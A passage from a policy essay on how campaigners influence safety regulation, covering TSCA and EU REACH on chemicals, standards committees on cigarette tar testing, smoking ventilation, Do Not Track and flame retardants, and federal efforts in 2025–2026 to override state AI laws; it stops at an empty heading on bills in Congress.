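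Campaigners now defend the act, including its protection of state powers. Clean Water Action's *Protect the Toxic Substances Control Act from the Chemical Lobby!* asks supporters to tell Congress that the law is working. In August 2026 more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken it, as SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports. Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, report that Congress put off the amendments as the midterm elections approached and extended EPA's fee authority only to 11 December. Campaigners therefore did not have to win a vote, and Democrats then won both chambers. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not make larger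 changes.

The same Congress did little to replace state action on PFAS. In August the Senate rejected a Democratic measure to stop a further delay in federal reporting on these chemicals. Susan Collins of Maine, whose state has one of the strictest PFAS laws, was the only Republican to support it (Borst 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*).

### One regime for Europe

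The European Union chose a single system, REACH, which has been in force since 2007. It requires companies to register any chemical they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year. They must also supply safety data, with more tests required for larger quantities. A company that does not supply the data cannot sell the chemical, even if the regulator has no evidence that it is dangerous.

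Companies need special permission to use some of the most dangerous substances. For others, a member country or the European Chemicals Agency can propose a restriction, which applies across the Union if the European Commission adopts it with the member countries' support. A country generally cannot ban a use that REACH already regulates. It can take emergency action, but if the Commission accepts an emergency ban or restriction, the country must then begin the process for a Union-wide rule.

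A campaign group that persuades one government can thus get its proposal considered for the whole Union. In 2023, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway, which takes part in REACH without being an EU member, proposed restricting about 10,000 PFAS across the Union. Government scientists spent years preparing the proposal, and the agency received more than 5,600 comments on it, many from companies. Few citizen groups could produce or answer evidence on that scale. Countries can still act first where REACH has no rule, as France did in 2025 when it passed a ban on PFAS in cosmetics and most clothing.

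### When a strict rule pulls others up

The political scientist David Vogel called the upward spread of strict rules the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). His main example is car emissions. California's market was too large for manufacturers to abandon, so they built cars that met its standards. A company that has already paid to meet a strict rule loses little if its home government adopts the same rule, and it may gain an advantage over rivals that have not. In the 1980s German carmakers, which sold many cars in the United States, were more willing than French and Italian ones to accept American-style limits in Europe, so environmental groups had an ally with money.

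Vogel expected this only where the strict market is large and important to outside companies and the rule concerns the product they sell there. His later book *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) describes how Europe became stricter than the United States on many risks, including chemicals, after about 1990. American exporters complied with REACH, but Congress did not adopt its registration system, even in the 2016 law.

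Whether a company applies a state's rule nationally also depends on the cost of making two versions. Suppose a firm sells 100 million bottles of detergent a year, 12 million of them in California, and a safer formula costs 10 cents more per bottle. Using it everywhere would add $8.8 million a year to the cost of bottles sold outside California. If a separate California version costs $5 million a year to make and distribute, the firm will sell two versions, and people elsewhere will not get the safer formula. Once states that account for more than half of the firm's sales require the safer formula, selling only that version costs less. Groups such as Safer States therefore have reason to keep seeking restrictions in more states even after California has acted.

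A small state has less influence because a company can stop selling there. Rules about how a factory operates may not spread at all. A Texas plant can release more solvent into the air than a Dutch one and still sell the same detergent in Rotterdam.

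## Standards committees for cigarettes, web tracking and fire safety

Safety laws often depend on a measurement. The European Union limits the tar a cigarette may release to 10 milligrams, but the amount varies with how hard a person smokes, so somebody has to specify a test. Legislatures usually leave this work to standards bodies, most of them private organisations whose committees write technical specifications by consensus and vote. Few legislators read these specifications, even when they determine which products are legal.

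### How a committee works

Two organisations in Geneva account for 85% of international product standards, according to Büthe and Mattli's *The New Global Rulers*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most subjects, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical goods. Each accepts one national body per country and gives it one vote on a finished draft (AICGS, 2011). The American member of ISO is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

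A campaigner cannot join ISO directly and usually takes part through a national committee that follows the subject, which may charge a fee or require membership of the national standards body. These committees send experts to the international drafting group and decide how their country will vote. Most of the people on them work for companies, test laboratories, government agencies or consultancies. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, instead has member organisations that pay dues according to their size and location, and it can also invite individual experts.

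Participants or their employers normally pay for the time and travel that committee work requires. Suppose an engineer costs an employer $160,000 a year, spends a quarter of their time on a three-year project and attends six meetings abroad at $3,000 each. The employer would spend $138,000. A manufacturer whose products must pass the test can easily justify that, but an advocacy group with five staff probably cannot. Standards bodies get most of their income from members' dues and sales of the documents, so most standards are under copyright and cost money to read.

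A project begins when somebody proposes it and enough members agree to take part. A small working group writes a draft and sends it to the national committees for comment. The group responds to the comments and revises the draft, often several times. Consensus at ISO and the IEC means that no important interest still firmly opposes a substantial part of the draft. The chair judges whether the committee has reached consensus, and one member who keeps objecting cannot block it alone.

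The countries then vote. A draft normally passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against. Abstentions do not count. A minority of countries can therefore block a standard even when it lacks the votes to pass its own.

A published standard is voluntary, but a law, building code or purchasing contract can make it binding by citing it. The EU's tobacco directive, for example, cites four ISO standards by number. If a law cites a standard without fixing the edition, the committee can later change what the law requires by revising the standard. Other European laws, including the AI Act, treat standards as an optional way to show compliance.

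### Why early information matters

Political scientists used to disagree about whether engineers set international standards by choosing the best technical solution or powerful countries get their way. Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe addressed that question in *Setting International Standards* (2003) and gave a different answer in their later book. Their summary in The Regulatory Review, *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), says that a country's influence depends on how well its interested parties are organised at home, not on its economic power.

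Timing is the main reason. By the time a draft reaches a formal vote, the working group has settled the scope, definitions and test method, and some companies may have started designing products around them. People who first hear about the project at the vote can do little except object, whereas in its first month they could have proposed wording.

Some national bodies pass this information on much better than others. In Germany and most other European countries, a single body covers nearly every subject, and trade associations pass their members' views to it. The United States has hundreds of private standards organisations, many of them competitors, and ANSI coordinates them only loosely. An American company may learn of an international project late, or find other Americans backing several different proposals. Büthe and Mattli argue that timely information and a single national voice bring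 influence, and support this with surveys of businesses in several countries and industries.

According to AICGS, American companies often offered another explanation, complaining that European countries vote as a bloc at ISO and the IEC, where each has as many votes as the United States. Both explanations could be true, since countries that coordinate well at home may also coordinate with their neighbours. Companies that disliked a standard may also be more likely to remember being told about it too late, which would bias the surveys.

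These surveys covered businesses, but the argument applies more strongly to safety groups. A trade association can follow a committee's work programme for hundreds of members, while most consumer groups have nobody doing this. Their national committee may also have no reason to contact them.

### The smoking machine

Most cigarette filters have tiny holes that let in fresh air, which dilutes the smoke. The machine in the ISO test holds the cigarette by its end and leaves the holes open, but a smoker's lips and fingers cover many of them. A manufacturer can therefore lower the official tar reading by adding holes, without making the cigarette much safer to smoke.

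A stricter procedure, which Canada's health ministry developed, blocks the holes and takes bigger puffs more often. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, a study of Australian cigarettes, gives the settings for both:

| | ISO test | Canadian Intense test |
|---|---|---|
| Puff volume | 35 millilitres | 55 millilitres |
| Time between puffs | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Filter holes | Open | Fully blocked |

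If a cigarette's holes supply 80% of the air in each puff, a 35-millilitre puff in the ISO test contains 7 millilitres of smoke from the tobacco and 28 of fresh air. The machine collects 7 millilitres of smoke a minute, compared with 110 in the Canadian test. If the holes supply only 30% of the air, the ISO machine collects 24.5 millilitres a minute, and the gap between the tests is much smaller. The differences in tar do not match these ratios exactly, partly because a cigarette burns out sooner when the machine puffs harder, but the brands with the lowest official readings tend to have the largest gaps.

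This helps explain why published figures vary so much. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), from a website run by a Dutch anti-smoking foundation, says that cigarettes in actual use release on average two to three times as much tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. DutchNews.nl's *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022) reports that tar can reach 26 times the official norm. That would be an implausible 260 milligrams from one cigarette, so the figure is probably relative to a heavily ventilated brand's own ISO reading.

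In 2001, Stella Bialous and Derek Yach used the tobacco companies' internal documents to examine the origins of the ISO test. They found that ISO's tobacco committee had relied heavily on evidence and methods from CORESTA, an industry research organisation, and that companies also had a strong presence on the national committees. Health agencies had little part in the work. Paul Blokhuis, then the Dutch junior health minister, also said in 2018 that the tobacco lobby had heavily influenced the body that devised the test, according to DutchNews.nl.

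There is a reasonable case for a fixed test, since people smoke differently and no machine can copy them all. The ISO method may satisfy a regulator that only wants consistent results across laboratories. But European law also uses the readings to enforce health limits of 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide per cigarette. When the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, used a test that covers the holes, every brand exceeded the limits for tar and carbon monoxide, and only three stayed within the limit for nicotine (*A comparison between the WHO Intense method and the ISO method*, 2023).

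### Eight years in court

In 2018 the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, which runs the TabakNee site, asked the Dutch product safety authority to take these cigarettes off the market. Fourteen others joined the request, including a hospital, a federation of cancer patients' organisations and associations of lung doctors, cardiologists and dentists. The authority refused because the cigarettes passed the ISO test.

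Only the foundation, a small organisation in a coalition that would have looked impressive at a legislative hearing, had standing to challenge the refusal. The district court held that the medical and patient groups represented the interests of their members or of health care in general, not the public interest behind the emission limits (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2022). It also denied standing to Amsterdam's city executive, which had joined the case.

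The Rotterdam court had first sent questions to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which upheld the directive in February 2022 (case C-160/20). In *Filter cigarettes* (2022), it ruled that the law allowed only the ISO method for testing cigarettes against the limits. It also ruled that the tobacco industry's part in writing the standards did not make the directive invalid, and that judges could not assess the directive's validity using health studies that appeared after the EU adopted it in April 2014.

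The judgment did partly help the foundation. The EU had never published the four ISO standards in its Official Journal, where people can read the law for free, so the standards did not bind the general public. They did bind manufacturers, who could obtain them from national standards bodies. If the standards did not bind the foundation, the Dutch court would have to consider whether the test measured what a cigarette releases when somebody smokes it as intended.

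In November 2022 the Rotterdam court ruled that it did not, and gave the authority six weeks to start ensuring that cigarettes met the limits. But the judges said choosing a replacement test was up to the European Commission. Without one, they could not decide whether any particular cigarette broke the law.

The government appealed even though it largely agreed with the foundation about the test. In a 2023 letter to the EU's health commissioner (*update measurement tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide*), the Dutch Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport asked for a method that covers the holes. It said it wanted to act strongly against the cigarettes but needed a solid legal basis, and warned that a final ruling might remove almost all filter cigarettes from Dutch shops.

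The appeal led to a second set of questions for the EU court, which answered them in April 2026. It held that people must have free access to standards that a health law makes compulsory, and that the EU must bear the cost, even if the standards are under copyright. The foundation still lost, because it had been able to read the standards. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), it therefore could not rely on any other test. TabakNee says that the foundation had read the standards in the Dutch standards body's library for the lawsuit, and suggests that someone who had never seen them might do better.

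The Dutch appeals tribunal followed this ruling in October 2026 and ended the case, as Nieuws.nl's *College wijst strengere meetmethode sjoemelsigaretten af* (2026) reports. The authority therefore does not have to use the stricter test. The National Committee Against Smoking, a French campaign group, points out in *Cigarette emissions* (2026) that the EU court also made it harder for national authorities to rely on other methods when these show higher exposure.

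The Commission could have changed the test at any point, because the directive lets it adapt the method to new science without a new law. It has also been reviewing the whole directive, and in April 2026 it said it intended to propose a revision that year (European Commission, 2026). The Dutch foundation had good laboratory evidence, a sympathetic government and eight years of legal help, but it could not change a test that a committee had written long before the foundation took an interest.

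### Ventilation as an alternative to smoking bans

Tobacco companies also took part in developing Standard 62, which specifies how much fresh air a building needs. ASHRAE, an American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, publishes the standard, and many local building codes cite it. If the standard gave a ventilation rate for restaurants that allow smoking, an owner could tell the city council that the restaurant's air already met the engineers' definition of acceptable and that a smoking ban was unnecessary.

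This suited what Ellen Merlo of Philip Morris called "accommodation". *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* describes a 1991 plan in which the Tobacco Institute recommended research to "encourage adoption of a ventilation standard" and discourage a workplace smoking ban. The plan's immediate target was the federal workplace safety agency, but an engineering standard that allowed for smoking would have helped the industry in any dispute over a ban.

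Bialous and Stanton Glantz studied Standard 62 in 2002, again through industry documents. They found that tobacco companies had been involved in ventilation standards for over twenty years, directly and through consultants and allies, while the main health groups had largely stayed away. The volunteers winning in city councils could seldom argue about air-exchange rates, and the committee's work attracted little publicity.

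The industry's position in ASHRAE weakened as health experts began to take part and medical evidence grew. In 1999 the society removed a statement that its ventilation rates could accommodate a moderate amount of smoking, and in 2005 it declared that banning smoking was the only effective way to eliminate the health risk indoors. By then many cities and several states had settled by law whether to allow smoking indoors. ASHRAE's members included many engineers with no stake in tobacco, which may be why evidence counted for more there than in ISO's tobacco committee.

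### Do Not Track

Consumer groups were present from the start when W3C tried to write a standard for online privacy. Browser makers had begun adding a setting called Do Not Track, which sent each website a signal that the user did not want to be tracked. The signal did not block tracking, and websites could ignore it. In September 2011 W3C set up a working group to decide how the signal should work and how websites should respond to it.

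Ten consumer and privacy organisations sent the group joint comments the following January (Tien and Simpson, 2012, *Community Group comments on W3C DNT*). Browser makers, advertisers, academics and government officials also took part. *Zeroing in on DNT:1* (2012), by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, describes a three-day meeting of sixty representatives in Washington that April and calls the process one where "everyone has a voice".

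The W3C group did not agree on what "tracking" meant. According to *ISSUE-5* (2011), an entry in the group's list of open questions, some people thought it covered everything a website recorded about its own visitors, while others thought it meant following a person from one company's site to another's.

A man might read about diabetes on a news site and then visit an online shoe shop, both of which carry code from the same advertising company. Under the first meaning, the news site tracks him when it records which articles he opens. Under the second, only the advertising company tracks him, because it can connect the two visits. The choice of definition affected companies unequally, because a large platform could learn a great deal from activity on its own pages, while an independent advertising network depended on other companies' sites.

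There was also disagreement about what companies had to stop doing when a user sent the signal. Nearly everyone accepted that they should stop showing that user advertisements based on browsing. MediaPost, a trade publication, reports that advertisers still wanted to collect data for purposes such as market research, while privacy advocates wanted the collection itself to end. A user could switch on the signal, stop seeing advertisements for diabetes treatments and assume it had worked, while companies continued to store their browsing history.

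In July 2013 the group had to choose between a draft from its leaders and one from the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body. The co-chairs, law professor Peter Swire and computer scientist Matthias Schunter, rejected the industry draft. According to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track*, critics had argued that it did not meet the five criteria for Do Not Track that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had set out in 2012. One criterion was that the signal should limit the collection of data as well as its use.

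In *Establishing the Meaning of Do Not Track*, W3C defended the decision by pointing out that consensus "does not mean unanimity". The co-chairs had the authority to choose a text but could not make anyone follow it. CNNMoney (2013) counted 25 major unresolved disagreements, including the definition of tracking. It also quoted Jonathan Mayer, a privacy researcher in the group, who thought the two sides were further apart than ever.

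Consumer Watchdog records that the advertising alliance walked out that September, calling the group "a forum that has failed". In a poll of the remaining members that followed, 16 voted to continue with the leaders' plan and 26 voted against. Twenty were willing to stop work altogether and 22 were not. According to IAPP, about 66 members did not vote, so the 42 who did made up roughly two-fifths of the group. Some organisations also had more than one voter.

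The group carried on, finishing the technical signal first and leaving the compliance rules until later. It eventually adopted a definition of tracking based on following a person across contexts. W3C closed the group in January 2019, citing a lack of use.

The group failed partly because the definition was hard to agree on, but also because advertisers did not need a standard. Committees settle difficult definitions when most members need one, as manufacturers of plugs and sockets do. Advertisers could continue collecting data if the group reached no agreement, so delay did them little harm, while it took up a good deal of privacy groups' staff time. Microsoft also made a compromise harder in 2012 by announcing that it would turn the signal on by default in its browser. Advertisers replied that a default did not express a user's choice, and honouring the signal would be more expensive if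 far more people sent it.

The privacy groups had enough influence to keep the industry's weaker text from becoming the official standard, but they could not get a strong standard into use. California's browser opt-out signal did not need advertisers' consent, because a law required companies to honor it and a regulator could enforce that law.

### Flame retardants in furniture

By 1980 a California rule called Technical Bulletin 117 required the foam in furniture to resist a small open flame for 12 seconds in a laboratory test. The rule did not name any chemical, but adding flame retardants to the foam was the cheapest way to pass. Many manufacturers used the same foam nationwide, so for several decades the rule also affected furniture sold in other states. Some of the chemicals turned up in house dust and breast milk, and animal studies linked several of them to cancer or to harm to the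 developing brain.

Scientists doubted that the foam test was saving lives. In a real sofa, the fabric covering the foam usually catches fire first. Michael Kirschner and Arlene Blum argue in Conformity (2009), a magazine for product-safety engineers, that fire deaths had fallen at a similar rate in states without the rule, probably because fewer people smoked and more homes had smoke detectors.

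Bills to change the rule repeatedly failed in the California legislature. One opponent, Citizens for Fire Safety, described itself as a coalition that included fire professionals and burn doctors, but a 2012 Chicago Tribune investigation found that its members were the three largest makers of flame retardants: Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products. Public hearings let ordinary parents speak, but they also let the industry present a hired witness with a moving story. David Heimbach, a burn surgeon, had testified on the group's behalf about babies who died in fires, but the reporters could find no record of the deaths he described. The group closed soon after the investigation.

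Governor Jerry Brown ordered a review that year, and the state agency responsible for the rule replaced the open-flame test with one that uses a smouldering cigarette. Manufacturers can pass it by choosing a suitable fabric, without adding flame retardants. The advocates won this change through the agency after the legislature had turned them down several times.

### The candle test for electronics

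A similar test nearly became an international standard for televisions and computers. In 2000 the National Association of State Fire Marshals, an American group, began warning that a fallen candle could ignite the plastic casing of a television. In 2002 it proposed to the IEC that casings heavier than 300 grams should have to stop burning on their own after contact with a small flame. Most existing casings met a lower grade, which required only that the plastic burn slowly.

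*The Case Against Candle Resistant Electronics* (Blum and Balan, 2015) reports 2008 estimates that suitable flame retardants would cost $11 to $23 for a $300 television. The electronics industry thought the candle-resistance test might add as much as 1.7 billion pounds of these chemicals a year worldwide, though campaigners more often cited hundreds of millions.

The evidence of danger was weak. Blum and Balan cite a 2007 report that candles ignited appliances of any kind in about 400 fires a year in the United States, causing less than one death a year on average. If a fifth of those appliances were consumer electronics, which is only a guess based on their share of appliance waste, candles ignited electronics in about 80 fires a year. Supporters of the test cited research suggesting that televisions caught fire far more often in Europe, where casings contained fewer flame retardants. Makers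 of brominated flame retardants had funded that research, which relied heavily on data from one Stockholm suburb and did not separate candle fires from electrical faults.

Kirschner and Blum describe close links between the fire marshals' association and the chemical industry. The association shared an address and some employees with Sparber & Associates, which lobbied for flame retardant makers. Peter Sparber had earlier worked for the Tobacco Institute and helped organise the association. The Chicago Tribune traced this to the cigarette companies' wish for fire officials to focus on flammable furniture instead of cigarettes that kept burning when dropped.

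People from the chemical industry joined national committees around the world and helped keep the proposal moving, as Büthe and Mattli would advise. Electronics trade associations objected that nobody had shown a real hazard. But according to Kirschner and Blum, many manufacturers stopped resisting, partly because the fire marshals had reportedly threatened to run advertisements showing their products in flames.

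Blum, a chemist campaigning against the furniture rule, heard about the candle test in November 2007, more than five years after it reached the IEC. A committee member told her that thirty countries were already voting and that she could see the text after it passed. A consultant's report had advised environmental groups that it was too late to influence the standard.

Blum recruited Kirschner, a consultant to the electronics industry whose firm belonged to ANSI, and he joined the American national committee. This gave the campaign access to the documents and to people who could explain the manufacturers' position. Over several months she assembled a 46-page paper on fire statistics, toxicology and recycling, with sections by specialists in each subject. Friends of the Earth, the Center for Environmental Health and two European networks found contacts on the national committees. Scientists,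 doctors, firefighters and environmental groups in 30 countries then took the arguments to their own committees.

Eighteen of the 31 countries that voted rejected the draft in 2008, according to the Center for Environmental Health's *Scientists, Researchers, NGOs, and DCA Lead Electronics Industry to Environmental Victory*. Eight votes against would have been enough to defeat it under the IEC's usual rule. The campaign also defeated related drafts at the IEC and in the United States and Canada.

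### Why a small group could win

Blum's coalition only asked countries to vote no, so it did not have to draft a better safety standard or persuade a majority to adopt one. Büthe and Mattli's argument about timing applies mainly to people who want to shape a standard's text. A group that arrives late can still block a standard if the committee's approval threshold is high and the group can reach enough voters. The Dutch foundation, by contrast, wanted to replace a test that was already law.

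The coalition also had expertise that the committee lacked, and a paper full of references was a suitable way to present it to engineers. Members of the IEC committee knew about electrical faults and internal heat, but few knew much toxicology. The 2003 report of a special group that the IEC had set up to study the proposal did not discuss the chemicals' health effects.

Allies in industry probably mattered at least as much. Electronics manufacturers sat on many of the national committees and would have had to pay for the new casings. They had already made the argument about fire statistics, and the coalition gave them health evidence and some protection against the charge of putting profits before safety. It is therefore hard to tell how many of the 18 votes were due to the campaign and how many to companies' objections to the cost. The fullest accounts come from the campaigners, who had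 reason to emphasise their own part. Still, they report that the manufacturers had been ready to let the test pass, and the companies had failed for several years to stop it on their own.

Voting by country helped as well. A small group could manage thirty national committees because all of them were considering the same document at about the same time, so one paper served for every country, and the international networks already had members in most of them. Thirty would have been too many if each committee had needed its own campaign over several years.

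Opponents of the candle test had to keep defending their victory. In 2011 the IEC published a second edition of the test as a technical specification, which has less standing than a full standard (IEC 2011, catalogue entry). Supporters kept trying to add the test to the main standards for televisions. *Another unneeded “candle” standard defeated* (2013), published by the Green Science Policy Institute, which Blum founded, reports six defeats for such proposals since 2008. Eleven European countries, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom, voted against the latest proposal.

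By this time the opponents had the European Environmental Citizens' Organisation for Standardisation, which represents environmental interests in standards work, watching the committees. It could warn them when a new draft appeared and explain how to respond. They needed that warning again in December 2014, when the IEC and its European counterpart opened another vote on turning the specification into a full standard.

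## AI: the attempts to override state laws

Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have used two large federal bills, an executive order, court cases and direct pressure on state legislators to try to stop states from regulating AI. Congress had not passed a law overriding the states by early December 2026, but several states had dropped or narrowed their own rules anyway.

### The moratorium

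The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. It would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI. House Republicans put it in a budget bill that the Senate could pass by a simple majority, without the 60 votes that most bills need. But the Senate's Byrd rule limits such bills to matters that affect the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition that states would have to meet to receive federal broadband grants.

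Supporters then renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", cut it to five years and exempted "generally applicable" laws, which treat AI like any other technology (Bullock, 2025, *AI Federalism*). A state could still have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, but it could not have made AI developers report serious incidents. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican who had helped negotiate the five-year version, decided that it left children and musicians too exposed and moved to delete it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted for removal once the measure was going to fail.

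State officials did much of the lobbying against the moratorium, and the safety groups did not have to pay for it. EPIC counts 40 attorneys general from both parties, hundreds of state legislators and hundreds of public interest organisations among the moratorium's opponents. An attorney general can usually get a senator's attention more easily than a new safety group can, and has a personal reason to protect the state's authority. Some state officials supported the moratorium, including Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who had signed the country's broadest AI law.

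On 20 November 2025 Republicans tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The wording was still unpublished when Bullock wrote about the attempt a few days later. Tobacco companies had used a similar method in state legislatures, but this time opponents were watching for it. According to Law360, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress that month to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws, and the defence bill passed without one.

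### The executive order

President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) on 11 December 2025. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot cancel a state law by itself, so this one relied mainly on lawsuits and money.

The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) created it on 9 January. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies had to consider refusing discretionary grants to states with such laws unless the states agreed not to enforce them during the grant period.

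The order also assigned tasks to two independent regulators. The Federal Communications Commission would consider overriding conflicting state laws with a national reporting standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when state laws requiring models to alter truthful answers conflict with the federal ban on deceiving consumers.

Finally, two presidential advisers had to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI laws. Their draft could not override state laws on child safety, on data centres or on a state government's own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposal to Congress, and not to the parts of the order on lawsuits and funding, though many people thought the whole order exempted child safety. Fortune (2026) reports a White House promise not to target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, but an administration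 can drop a promise more easily than it can change the text of an order.

Agencies were slow to carry out the funding threat. The broadband agency's notice was due in March 2026, but in June its head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that there was "no final decision", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Doris Matsui, a California Democrat who was backing a bill to repeal the order, objected that Congress had never made broadband money depend on whether a state regulates AI. The administration's implicit theory, as Lawfare explains it, is that the agency can consider a state's AI policy when it decides whether a use of the money is in the public interest, but no court has tested this.

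The notice had still not appeared by 29 September. States were waiting for up to $21 billion, partly because the agency had also not told them what they could spend it on. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) describes a letter in which senators of both parties asked for an answer. Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy signed it, so withholding the money also created political trouble for the administration.

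### Pressure on state bills

State legislators had to decide whether to risk losing federal money before anyone knew if the threat to withhold it was legal. In Missouri, a broad AI liability bill ran into trouble over the possible loss of $900 million in broadband funds, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. A supporter of the bill could argue that a court would probably protect the money, but a legislator from a rural district might not want to wait for the ruling.

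Utah's bill came from Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google. It would have required the largest AI developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophic harm and protecting children, and it would have protected employees who reported safety problems. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's Republican leadership in a short memo that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable".

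That left Fiefia with little to negotiate over. An industry lobbyist who dislikes a bill normally proposes changes, as the technology companies did with state privacy bills, and the sponsor can accept some of them to save the rest of the bill. The White House proposed no changes. It also objected even though the bill included child protection, which it had promised to leave alone. Republican legislators in Utah had to choose between a colleague and a president of their own party, and the bill did not pass.

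Fiefia later won his Republican primary, so defying the White House on AI did not prevent his nomination in a strongly Republican state. Other Republican legislators considering similar bills would have noticed. The result does not show that primary voters supported his AI bill, because they had many reasons for choosing a candidate.

Tennessee legislators compromised by keeping only the child-safety provisions of an AI bill. Ken Yager, a Republican state senator, had introduced the bill to cover both frontier models and companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or romantic partner. In March 2026 he told a committee about families harmed by such chatbots. Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, he supported an amendment that removed everything about frontier models. MultiState reports that similar frontier bills stalled or changed in Nebraska and Florida, while legislators increasingly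 turned to chatbots as the safer subject.

The pressure therefore affected safety groups unequally. Child-safety groups could still get laws passed in Republican states, and may even have gained because legislators were looking for an AI bill that the White House would tolerate. Catastrophic-risk groups lost places where they had found Republican sponsors. The two had been natural partners in Tennessee because a single bill served both, but the amendment gave child-safety groups most of what they wanted and catastrophic-risk groups nothing.

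### Colorado and Minnesota in court

Colorado's 2024 law covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a mortgage or a university place. Companies that made or used these systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and to assess and document the risks. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April to block it.

The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, which Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) describes as its first intervention against a state AI law. The department filed its own complaint, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), and relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's law would have required the developer of a hiring program, for example,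 to try to prevent it from rejecting more women than men, even if nobody designed it to do so. The Justice Department (2026) argued that this duty unlawfully pushes companies to take race and sex into account. It also objected that the law exempted programs meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

Three days later a federal magistrate judge stopped the state from enforcing the law, as McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* reports. The two sides had agreed to the pause, and the court did not decide whether the law was constitutional. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, xAI would wait to request an injunction until the state had written its regulations, and Colorado's attorney general would not enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on that request.

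Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower one, which Polis signed on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights, when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the xAI case delays it. EPIC notes that it drops many provisions that xAI had challenged.

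The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but it was not the main cause. Colorado had already postponed the old law in August 2025 because businesses and Polis himself wanted changes. A task force that Polis had convened began negotiating the replacement late that year, months before xAI sued. Technology companies, business groups, progressive organisations and labour groups took part, according to a news report on ArcaMax. They then asked legislators not to alter the main terms, and legislators mostly complied. Senator Robert Rodriguez called the result a bill "that nobody's happy with, but everyone can live with". Anyone outside the task force would have had little chance to change the bill.

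Some lawyers thought the replacement made xAI's case pointless, but LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that the case remained technically active and that the pause applied to the new law too. The attorney general did not plan to enforce either version until the regulations were finished, and their deadline was also 1 January 2027.

A second case concerned Minnesota's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude or sexual pictures of real people. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1 across the two chambers. xAI, whose Grok system can generate images, sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. It argued that the ban violated freedom of speech.

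The Justice Department filed a statement in August supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban but took no side on the injunction, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*. The department argued that the state's law went further than federal law. Minnesota had justified the ban partly by citing sexual images of children, so the child-safety exemption gave the state little protection in practice.

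The district judge refused an injunction on 4 September. He wrote that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" and faulted xAI for waiting almost three months to sue (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). A federal appeals court has since sided with xAI and put the ban on hold during the lawsuit (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*), but that does not settle whether the ban is valid.

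By September 2026 the task force had not started a lawsuit of its own against a state, but the Justice Department had become a party to a case in Colorado and had supported xAI in one in Minnesota. In both cases a wealthy company sued first. A state has to pay for its defence each time, and a small legislature may prefer not to pass a law that both xAI and the federal government could challenge in court.

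The FTC's part of the order moved more slowly. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that in July the agency proposed a policy statement on companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws such as Colorado's. The statement warns that these companies might be deceiving consumers. If the FTC adopted it, a company could face a federal penalty for obeying a state law, and the courts would have to decide which law the company should follow.

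### Bills in Congress

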